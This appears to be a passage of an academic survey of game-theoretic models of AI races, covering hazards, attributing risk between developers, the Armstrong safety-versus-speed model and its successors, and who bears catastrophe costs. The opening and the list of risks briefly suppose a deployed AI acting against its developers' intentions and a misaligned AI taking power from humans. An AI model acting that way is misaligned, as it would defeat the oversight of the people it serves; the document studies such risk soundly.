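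*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that a deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. For AIs that stay in use, modellers often work with a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), which is about 11 percent here.

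Hazards can be added across actors even when probabilities can't. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing labs have a combined hazard of 1.39, and each contributes an equal 0.46. A lab with that hazard would have a 37 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on its own. Adding the three hazards and converting the sum to a probability gives the correct total of 75 percent, while adding the three probabilities would give 111 percent.

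A hazard also shows what restraint can achieve against a rival that will never stop. Suppose that A's AI and B's AI would each cause a catastrophe once every ten years on average. The average wait is five years if both remain in use and ten if A withdraws its AI. The extra five years might matter to the people who would live through them. But a catastrophe within a century is almost certain either way, so A's restraint achieves almost nothing in a model that counts only the final probability.

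### Several risks from the same race

So far, each actor has had a single p for a single kind of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AGI brings several independent catastrophic risks, where a catastrophe means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They list five:

- an AI with the wrong goals takes power from humans
- a person or group uses an obedient AI to dominate the world
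- a country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of AI-driven disruptions leads to the collapse of society
- people gradually hand over control to AIs that individually do as they are told

An AI is *aligned* if it acts as its developers or users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that aligning every AI would by itself remove only the first risk on the list. If each of the five had an independent 5 percent chance, the total would be 23 percent, and perfect alignment would lower it only to 19 percent. (The numbers are only for illustration, as they do not give probabilities.)

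Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the danger doesn't end with the first aligned AGI. A later, more powerful system might be misaligned, or someone might misuse AGI after years without misuse. If they are right, the winner-only rule leaves out much of the risk. Its defenders can reply that the winner would be powerful enough to prevent these later disasters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, since a small lead may not be enough to dominate rivals who can steal or sabotage the winner's AI.

 

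The claim that the five risks are independent is harder to defend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean that the five hypotheses rest on different assumptions, so that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others, which is a weaker condition than statistical independence. They also argue that racing makes these catastrophes more likely by leaving less time for caution, and a common cause like this would tend to make the risks rise and fall together. Two of the risks may also be linked in the opposite direction, since they note that learning that an AI takeover is unrealistic might make catastrophic misuse more likely.

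Some of the five risks are also hard to assign to one actor. A preventive war needs at least two countries, and the gradual loss of control comes from competition among many developers. Neither p_A nor p_B includes a danger that exists only because both actors are racing. A model could add a term for this danger that applies when both build, and that term could turn the game into Chicken.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the extra danger by lowering each side's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. A side still gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back and 0 if it holds back alone. Each side still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so in this table the additional risks strengthen the case for an agreement without removing the incentive to break it.

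### Dividing the total between actors

Suppose that A has a p of 0.3 and B has a p of 0.2, and that the risks are independent. The at-least-one rule gives a total of 0.44. There are several ways to say how much of it is due to each actor:

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| As the last to join | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Shapley value | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

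The standalone figures show how dangerous each actor would be if the other built nothing. They are useful for comparing the safety of two projects, but adding them double-counts the 0.06 chance that both AIs would cause a catastrophe.

An actor's last-to-join figure is how much the total would fall if that actor stopped and the other carried on. An actor deciding whether to build needs this number. These figures leave out the 0.06, because neither actor can remove it by stopping alone.

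The *Shapley value* averages the amount an actor adds to the total risk over every order in which the actors could join. A adds 0.30 if it joins first and 0.24 if it joins second, so its share is 0.27. The actors' shares always sum to the total. If each AI is equally likely to act first when both would cause a catastrophe, 0.27 is the probability that A's AI is the one that causes it.

Gan also divides his total by which country's AI causes the catastrophe first. In the full-speed race, the leader accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points and the follower for 13. He warns that these shares don't measure the risk each country would pose alone, or how much removing it would lower the total. The leader alone would have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the follower adds 5 points to the total. The follower's other 8 points are cases where its AI causes a catastrophe that the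 leader's AI would otherwise have caused later.

### Parfit's objection to shares

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejects the "share-of-the-total" view, which judges an act by its share of a joint result. He argues that we should instead ask what difference the act makes compared with the alternatives.

The magazine Philosophy Now retells one of his examples. A hundred people will die unless you and three others all join a rescue. You could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people by yourself. Your share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so on the share-of-the-total view you should leave and save the fifty. But if you leave, the hundred die, so joining saves fifty more people than leaving.

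Shares can mislead an AI developer in the same way. In the example with a total of 0.44, suppose h is 10 and A would gain a guaranteed 2.5 from building. A's Shapley share of the expected harm is 2.7, which suggests that building would leave A worse off. But if B is building anyway, A's AI adds only 2.4 to A's expected harm, so A gains by building. The Shapley value may be a fair way to divide a bill, but it doesn't measure the effect of an actor's choice.

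Looking only at differences lets each actor say, correctly, that its own AI makes little difference, even when the total risk is high. If A and B each have a p of 0.9, the total is 0.99, but either actor would lower it by only 0.09 by stopping alone. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act makes no difference by itself.

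Philosophers disagree about whether Parfit can consistently say this. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Ben Eggleston argues that Parfit's answer implies that merely taking part in a harmful group can matter morally, which conflicts with his reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view. Whatever the answer is for an actor choosing alone, two actors negotiating an agreement can choose together to stop both AIs, which removes the entire 0.99.

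## How competition sets each actor's probability of causing harm

An actor with a p of 0.9 usually has some control over that probability. It could lower p by testing its AI for longer, assigning more people to safety or waiting until it understands the technology better, but any of these might make it lose the race. Models with a fixed choice between racing and pausing leave out these options. Tan lets safety improve over time, but he takes the rate of improvement as given and leaves the choice of how much to spend on safety to companion work.

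### Trading safety for speed

The journal *AI and Society* published the model of Armstrong and colleagues in 2016, three years after the technical report. In it, n teams race to build the first AI:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI and wins.
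4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the winner's p is 1 − s. Under the winner-only rule, this is also the total risk.
5. After a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e.

The last symbol, e, is *enmity*, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

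The capability range µ determines how much a team improves its chance of winning by skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution always adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, the average gap between two teams is more than three points, so a team that is behind can rarely catch up by dropping precautions. If µ is 0.1, a team can overtake any rival by being slightly less careful.

### Choosing without knowing who is ahead

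Armstrong and colleagues consider a case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real situation at the time, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, say 0.01, two things happen:

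- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ. Winning gives it s on average, while losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − e)s, so each extra win is worth es. The expected gain is 0.01 × es/µ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by 0.01. This matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is 0.01/n.

The teams are in equilibrium when the two are equal, at s = µ/(en). If µ is greater than en, every team chooses total safety.

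With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, the safety level s is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 0.25. At that level, a team that cuts s by 0.01 gains 0.005 and loses 0.005. If both teams started from total safety, a team making the same cut would gain 0.0067 and lose only 0.005, so each would start cutting.

Adding rivals lowers the expected harm from a team's small cut in safety, but doesn't change how much the cut raises its chance of winning. The expected harm falls because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, and a loser's carelessness harms nobody in this model. With ten teams, each would discount the danger it adds by 90 percent.

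### When teams know more

In the private-information version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/K, where K is 1 + e(n − 1), or total safety if x is above K. A weak team takes more risk because it seldom wins and so seldom suffers from its own carelessness.

In the example, K is 2. Even the most capable team possible, with an x of 1.5, chooses a safety level of only 0.75, the level that everyone chooses in ignorance. Weaker teams choose less. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5, and the risk of disaster doubles to 0.50.

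With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the winner's safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken. If it chooses safety level s, the second team can win only with a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses s = 0.3, which gives a p of 0.7. If the teams are level, disaster is certain (p = 1).

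Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the total risk in each case:

| Information | Winner's safety | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Private | x/K | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ < K; (K/µ)^n/(n + 1) if µ ≥ K |
| Public | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; the same plus (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) if µ ≥ e |

In the example, the risk is 0.25 with no information, 0.50 with private information and 0.52 with public information. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, since the teams would be better off not knowing.

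In the paper's model, danger doesn't always increase as teams learn more about each other, although the abstract says it does. Ignorance is always safest, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer when µ is below 1.67.

### More teams and less enmity

Here is the risk for several combinations, with µ still at 1.5:

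| | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging into joint projects. They also consider merging the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

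Extra teams raise the risk in the table, but they can lower it when information is private and µ is large. The winner is careless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8. By then the risk is only about 5 percent either way, so this isn't much of an argument for splitting up AI projects. (Armstrong and colleagues say that adding teams certainly makes things worse when µ is low. By their own formula, five teams are safer than two at every µ if enmity is below 1/11.)

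### What the cap on enmity hides

Enmity can't exceed 1 in this model, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers the two equally bad.

To compare this with models that use b and h, let b be what a team gains by winning instead of losing, and h what it loses if a disaster happens instead of a rival's success. Rescaling the payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and victory is worth 1 gives

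e = b/(b + h).

Full enmity therefore means that h is 0. The risks of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.52 apply to teams that would lose nothing from a disaster except the prize. If the disaster is human extinction and the alternative is coming second in a market, e should be far lower.

In the opening example of two states, b is 4 and h is 30, which gives an enmity of about 0.12. At that enmity, with two teams and a µ of 1.5, the risk is 0 with no information, 0.19 with private information and 0.08 with public information. People who cite this model as evidence that racing is very dangerous should state the enmity they assume.

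With these values of n and µ, the private-information risk never falls below about 0.15 as long as enmity is above zero. A weak team can beat only a weaker rival, and in this equilibrium weaker teams are even more careless. The weak team therefore cuts its own safety to keep that rival from winning, even if it hardly cares about the prize.

Capping enmity at 1 also rules out actors that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention that higher enmity is possible but don't analyze it, although their method still works there. At an enmity of 2, the risk rises to 0.63 with no information and 0.67 with private information. With public information it stays at 0.52, because the second team has already cut its safety to zero and can't threaten to cut any more. Public information is then the safest of the three cases, so the paper's best-known result depends on the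 cap.

### A race that luck can decide

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the set-up for two states but add luck. If the scores are k_A and k_B, state A wins with probability

e^(m·k_A)/(e^(m·k_A) + e^(m·k_B)),

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10 and more than 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

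Luck makes states more careful because reducing safety raises their chance of winning by less. Consider two states that are equally capable and know it. A small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut. Weighing this gain against the added danger, each state chooses a safety level of s = 2/(em), where e is again enmity, or total safety if that value is above 1. At full enmity, each state's p is 0 when m is 2, 0.5 when m is 4 and 0.8 when m is 10, compared with 1 in the 2013 model.

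Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is never more dangerous than private information, but disagree with them about what happens when states also learn about each other. With public information, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). With a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. If luck plays no part, the earlier formulas give a risk of about 0.495 for both, so in this example the extra risk from public information fades again in extremely decisive races.

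They also find that safety becomes complete as enmity approaches zero, even with private information. This removes the remaining 0.15, which seems to come from assuming that the higher score always wins.

Another variant counts both states' safety levels instead of only the winner's, perhaps because both run dangerous tests before the race ends. The winner's level makes up a fraction γ of overall safety, and the loser's makes up the rest. In the example with two states, full enmity, no information and no luck, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts each state's safety level from 0.75 to 0.375 and raises the risk from 0.25 to 0.625.

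This increase comes entirely from the states' choices, because the two weights always sum to 1 and a second source of danger therefore adds no risk by itself. Half of the benefit of a state's precautions now goes to making a rival's victory safe, which a state at full enmity does not value. The 2013 model may therefore understate how careless rivals would be if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

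Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with historical cases. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress on intercontinental missiles. If the United States had been sure it was far behind, it might have given up. But the Soviets offered no proof, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They contrast this with the satellite race, in which a public launch revealed that the two sides were close, and the United States sped up.

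I would not put much weight on these cases.

Emery-Xu and colleagues picked a handful of races that fit, and they infer how much risk each state took mostly from how fast it moved. The missile build-up was also partly a contest over the number of missiles, which they themselves distinguish from a race to a new technology.

Their account of the atomic bomb fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily and worrying less about safety. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will cut the most corners on safety near the end of the race, when they know how to reach their goal and their systems are most capable.

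### Waiting as a form of caution

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which states can also wait. Each state's knowledge has three levels and rises at random over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. Once a state reaches the top level, the danger disappears. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e below 1, so a disaster is worse than losing.

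In the 2013 model with public information, the closest races are the most dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that this reverses when enmity is high and the trailing state still has a decent chance of winning with its current technology. The trailing state then deploys early and takes a large risk. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so the risk would fall. When enmity is lower or the trailing state's technology is poor, that state waits, and closer races are again more dangerous.

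The models' results differ because they use different assumptions about a laggard's chances. In the 2013 model, a team that is far enough behind can't win even if it takes no precautions. In the later model, a state's chance of success with a given version doesn't depend on how much its rival knows, so a state that is behind can still gamble on winning. This can also make the leader less careful, since it may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

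Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. A simplified, one-period version shows how. Let enmity be 0.5, and suppose a state can choose between two versions of its AI:

| Version | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% | 2% | −0.31 |
| Powerful | 60% | 25% | −0.325 |
| Powerful, after safety research | 60% | 20% | −0.30 |

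The research leads the state to switch from the weaker version to the powerful one, which raises the chance of a disaster from 2 to 20 percent. If the research had made the powerful version almost perfectly safe, everyone would have gained.

In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt carries a risk below about 17 percent. Just above that, the laggard can hold back, and above about 20 percent the leader can too. Stafford and colleagues always pick the equilibrium with the least risk, so real states could end up with more. They don't conclude that safety research is harmful in general, because at high enmity states may deploy dangerous technology anyway, and then making it safer helps.

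### Newer models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) returns to a direct choice between speed and safety, with each firm dividing limited resources between the two. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the winning AI is more likely to cause doom. This agrees with most of what Armstrong and colleagues found about the number of teams.

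Above a critical number of firms, the race continues even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce the risk in one market and increase it in another.

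The labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* choose only their speed, while the share of computing power they spend on safety stays fixed. Speed still affects p, a lab's probability of causing harm, because safety knowledge accumulates with time and a slower lab has more of it when its AI becomes dangerous. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and bearing only part of the hazard it adds would justify a lab in passing up a reduction of at most 0.0075, so the incentive to win the prize has to explain the rest.

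That split partly reflects an assumption, because the paper sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose the assumed speed. It still suggests that requiring more safety work would not be enough if labs kept racing. In the main example, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent.

Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may hold back from deploying AI to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk itself, and then too few firms deploy. The paper also finds that the advantage of moving first can lead to premature deployment, especially when the firms' technologies are similar.

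Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes it more tempting to break away from a safe pace. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to what they see. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Firms that keep choosing can also use it to detect a rival that speeds up.

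## Who bears the cost of a catastrophe

A developer's reason to be careful depends on how much of the damage it would suffer itself. Suppose that A's AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Here are five ways to divide the loss, with illustrative numbers:

| Sharing rule | A loses | B loses | Bystanders lose | A builds if b is above | The planner builds if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
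| Each actor suffers the full harm | 30 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| The actors split a fixed loss | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Only the risk-taker loses | 30 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Actors are unequally exposed | 10 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Bystanders suffer too | 30 | 30 | 540 | 3 | 60 |

The *internalised share* is the part of total harm that an actor counts when making a choice. It is 100 percent when only the risk-taker loses, 50 percent in the top two rows and 5 percent in the bottom one.

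A party that would bear only a small share of a catastrophe's harm can find it worthwhile to take a risk that is bad for the group. Suppose each of ten equal parties would lose 10 in a catastrophe, and one of them can gain 10 by taking a 20 percent risk of causing it. That party's expected loss is 2, less than its gain, so it takes the risk. The expected loss to all ten is 20, twice what that party gains.

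If an actor bears a share f of the total harm, it builds when b is greater than f × p × the total harm. Dividing both sides by f shows that an actor bearing one third of the harm behaves as if it bore all of it but stood to gain three times as much.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race among three labs in which a catastrophe from any one destroys what all three would have earned. Each lab therefore counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. The risk falls to 33 percent if each lab counts all the hazard it adds but still competes for the prize, and to 12 percent if the prize stops rewarding speed but each lab still counts only a third. Making both changes lowers it to 6 percent.

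The share of the hazard that labs internalise matters relatively more when AI is less dangerous. In a version of the model where racing carries a 25 percent risk, labs slow down more if they internalise the whole hazard than if the prize stops rewarding speed. In the main version, they slow down more if the prize stops rewarding speed.

### A full loss each, or part of one loss

In most models of AI catastrophe, every actor suffers the full harm. Roussel and colleagues call the loss of control over a superintelligence a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and allow the cost of losing control to exceed 1. Otherwise, they argue, an uncontrolled superintelligence would be no worse in the model than domination by a rival.

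Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that this assumes the disaster affects all firms equally, which might happen if the disaster led to a complete ban on the technology.

But even when a disaster leaves everyone with the same outcome, the winner loses more because it also loses the prize. The winner loses b + h, while everyone else loses only h. With the opening example's b of 4 and h of 30, the winner loses 34 and each of the others loses 30. The labs' losses are also unequal in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where the winner in the main example has four times as much to lose as each of the others.

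When states split a fixed loss, adding more states can make each one more willing to build AI. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 60 in total, each AI has a 0.1 probability of causing it, and each state would gain 2 from building. If two states split the loss equally, each expects to lose 3 from its own AI and holds back. If six states split it, each expects to lose only 1 and builds. If every state would instead lose 30 however many there were, both two and six states would hold back.

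The phrase "evenly distributed" in *A Theory of International AI Coordination* fits either rule. In its last example, the one that Aldana calls a Stag Hunt, each state loses the full 17 in a catastrophe. If the states split the 17 instead, each loses 8.5. As before, x is the net value to a state of its own project, y is the net value of the joint regime and r is the expected harm from the rival's project:

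| State | Harm to each | x | y | r | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | −5 | 0.19 | 5.1 | Cooperation dominant |
| A | 8.5 | −0.75 | 1.04 | 2.55 | Cooperation dominant |
| B | 17 | −0.2 | 2.71 | 10.2 | Cooperation dominant |
| B | 8.5 | 2.35 | 3.56 | 5.1 | Chicken |

When each state loses the full 17, both cooperate. When they split it, B gets 5.91 by cheating while A cooperates and 3.56 by cooperating, so it cheats. A stays in the regime anyway because its own project still isn't worth running, and its payoff falls from 1.04 to −1.51. B gains 2.35 by cheating and A loses 2.55, so cheating lowers their combined payoff even with the smaller harm.

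### When only the risk-taker loses

In a family of models by The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his colleagues, a disaster harms only the teams that skipped precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* describes one version, in which two teams race over many rounds. A safe team pays for precautions in every round, while an unsafe team skips them and advances v times as fast. Both earn money from intermediate products, and the first to finish wins a prize. If a disaster happens, unsafe teams lose everything they have gained, but safe teams keep their earnings.

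When the race is short, the prize matters much more than the intermediate earnings. Let p be the chance of a disaster when a team never takes precautions, and measure the prize so that a safe team winning alone would earn 1 per round. Leaving out the small intermediate earnings and costs, a team's payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 1/2 | 0 |
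| Team is unsafe | (1 − p)v | (1 − p)v/2 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/v. But a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe does better by being unsafe if p is below 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5), unsafe development prevails when p is between 33 and 78 percent, even though both teams would do better if both were safe.

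In this model, a team bears all the harm from any disaster it causes, so the dilemma must have another source. An unsafe team takes the prize from a safe one and ignores the safe team's loss. Making developers bear all the harm from their accidents therefore doesn't guarantee that they will develop AI at a safe pace.

In a long race, the intermediate earnings dominate, and who suffers a disaster affects how a team responds to a reckless rival. This example uses the paper's values for the market and the cost of safety, keeps v at 1.5 and assumes that customers never discover which teams skip precautions. Against an unsafe rival, a safe team earns 0.6 per round and an unsafe team earns 2(1 − p), so safety is the better choice if p is above 0.7. If a disaster also wiped out the safe team's earnings, that team would earn only 0.6(1 − p) and would do better to skip precautions at any p below 1.

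Customers who discover that a team is unsafe reject its products and buy from its rival, so a safe team can earn more when its rival is unsafe. If customers have a 50 percent chance of finding out, a safe team earns 1.8 per round against an unsafe rival and 1 against another safe team.

These results apply when every team competes with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* also places teams in networks, where each competes only with its neighbours. Arranging the teams in a regular grid barely changes the results. When a few teams have far more connections than the rest, unsafe development becomes less common across almost the whole range of risks and speeds.

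*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a more private risk. Two companies race for at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. A safe company pays a cost and advances by 1, while an unsafe company advances by 1.5. A company's chance of a setback depends only on how often it has been unsafe itself, so one company's recklessness can make another lose the prize but can't cause it a setback. The model therefore fits a product recall much better than a global catastrophe.

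### Unequal exposure

Real actors would rarely suffer equally. One state might rely more on AI to run its power grid, or have fewer people who could run the grid without it. Tan acknowledges that exposure probably varies but assumes it is the same for both players, and leaves unequal harm to future research. Aldana lets each state have its own h but gives both states the same value in his Deadlock, Chicken and Stag Hunt examples.

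Suppose that in the opening example b is still 4 and p is still 0.1, and that a catastrophe would do 50 units of harm to A and 10 to B. A's AI would cause A an expected harm of 5, so A holds back. B's AI causes B an expected harm of only 1, so B builds. A ends up with −5 and B with 3.

The total risk is lower than in the original example because only one state builds, but the state with the least to lose now makes the decision. B gains 3 by building and A loses 5, so both would be better off if A paid B 4 to stop. This deal would need a way to check that B had stopped, and B could demand another payment later.

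An actor that protects itself can also make the race more dangerous. If A used backups and emergency planning to lower its loss from 50 to 30, the expected harm to A from its own AI would be 3, so A would build. A's payoff would rise from −5 to −2, before subtracting the cost of the preparations. B's payoff would fall from 3 to 2 because A's AI would add a second source of risk.

### Bystanders

Bystanders make no choices in these models, so including them changes what the planner should do but not what any actor will do. Their losses are easy to miss when the actors are content. In the Deadlock example with an h of 10, both states build and each gets 2, so neither wants an agreement. If 20 other states build nothing but would also lose 10 each in a catastrophe, the two AIs impose an expected harm of 2 on each bystander, or 40 in total, while the builders gain 4 between them.

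The bystanders could pay the builders to stop. If each bystander paid 0.25, the builders would get 5 instead of 4, and each bystander would avoid an expected loss of 2. But each would prefer to let the others pay. The bystanders would have to organise before they could bargain, and the builders might keep raising the price.

Labs that coordinate with each other can still ignore harm to outsiders. The lowest risk in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 6 percent, comes from a rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out everyone else's losses. Suppose three labs would lose 10 each in a catastrophe and the rest of the world would lose 970. A lab acting alone counts 1 percent of the total harm, and the three labs acting together count 3 percent. An agreement among labs may therefore be much better than a race and still be far too risky for everyone else.

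*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) includes bystanders in a model of ordinary security breaches. A firm that deploys AI has a probability p of a breach that costs it h and costs outsiders z times as much. The total expected harm is (1 + z)ph, but the firm counts only ph. If outsiders lose four times as much as the firm, the firm counts 20 percent of the harm. The risk of breaches makes the firm deploy less AI, but it may still deploy more than is best for society.

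The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem outside formal models. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the potential harms fall on third parties. Its example is AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which harms the victims psychologically and socially.

### Which rule fits which disaster

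Human extinction is the clearest case for assigning the full harm to every actor in a model. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls existential risk "non-excludable", meaning that no party can avoid the danger while others face it. A developer that wins by hurrying faces the same loss of control as everyone else. Extinction also affects states that build no AI, so a model with two actors and no bystanders leaves out most of the harm, even if it predicts the actors' behaviour correctly.

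Different dangers of a race need different rules for allocating harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* distinguishes three dangers for the United States: losing the race, provoking a war that might turn nuclear, and losing control of a superintelligence. Losing the race harms the loser and benefits its rival. A war would probably do the most harm to the countries fighting it, though a nuclear war could also devastate countries that took no part. Only the loss of control clearly fits the assumption that everyone loses together. A model that combines all three dangers in a single h can't represent these differences.

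Disasters that society survives are the hardest to classify. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives the example of AI that badly damages critical infrastructure but leaves society able to recover. Such a disaster might ruin the country where it happened and leave a rival in a stronger position. Even a worldwide ban on AI afterwards would hurt a company that sells only AI more than one with other businesses.

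The rule for dividing harm also determines whether an actor wants its rival to be safe. Suppose A could share safety research that would lower B's probability of causing a catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.05. If a catastrophe caused by B would do 30 units of harm to A, sharing the research would raise A's expected payoff by 1.5. If only B would suffer, A would gain nothing by sharing. If the catastrophe would leave A better off by 10, sharing would lower A's expected payoff by 0.5.

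The same AI could cause a local accident or extinction, so the relative likelihood of the two matters as much as the total risk. Suppose B's AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and A would gain 5 from a local accident in B but lose 200 from extinction. If one in ten disasters would be an extinction, A expects to lose 1.55 from B's AI and has good reason to help make it safer. If one in a hundred would be an extinction, A expects to gain about 0.3 and has a reason to keep its safety research to itself.

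## Whether a catastrophe shared by all deters anyone

A larger catastrophe can make actors more careful, as in the opening example, where raising h from 30 to 60 stops both states from building. In Tan's model, however, a catastrophe that both sides suffer has no effect on when either deploys its AI, however large the harm. Roussel and colleagues find that a large enough shared harm gives each state a selfish reason to pause. Both models have two actors, and in both, each actor suffers the full h in a catastrophe. Their results differ because they make different assumptions about what the rival does when an actor waits.

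### Why the harm cancels

Tan, who works in finance, starts from the theory of irreversible investment. A firm that could lose a lot by investing too early usually does better to wait and learn more. A race weakens this argument because a rival may take the prize while the firm waits, but many people still expect a terrible enough risk to deter everyone.

In Tan's model, the first actor to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays an investment cost c. With probability p, its AI causes a catastrophe that costs each actor h. Otherwise the leader collects a prize b. (In the opening example, an actor received b even if a catastrophe happened. Here it receives b only if the AI is safe.) If the follower gets no part of the prize, the payoffs are:

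- Leader: (1 − p)b − ph − c
- Follower: −ph

Both payoffs include the expected harm, −ph, so it drops out when an actor compares leading with following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The actor prefers to lead whenever (1 − p)b is greater than c, that is, whenever b exceeds the *pre-emption threshold*, c/(1 − p).

Tan compares it with two other thresholds. The *break-even threshold* is the prize at which the leader's own payoff reaches zero, so that deploying is as good for the leader as a world in which nobody deploys. The *planner's threshold* is the prize at which the two actors' payoffs add up to zero. If c is 1 and p is 0.5, the thresholds are:

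| Threshold | Formula | h = 100 | h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | c/(1 − p) | 2 | 2 |
| Break-even | (c + ph)/(1 − p) | 102 | 1,002 |
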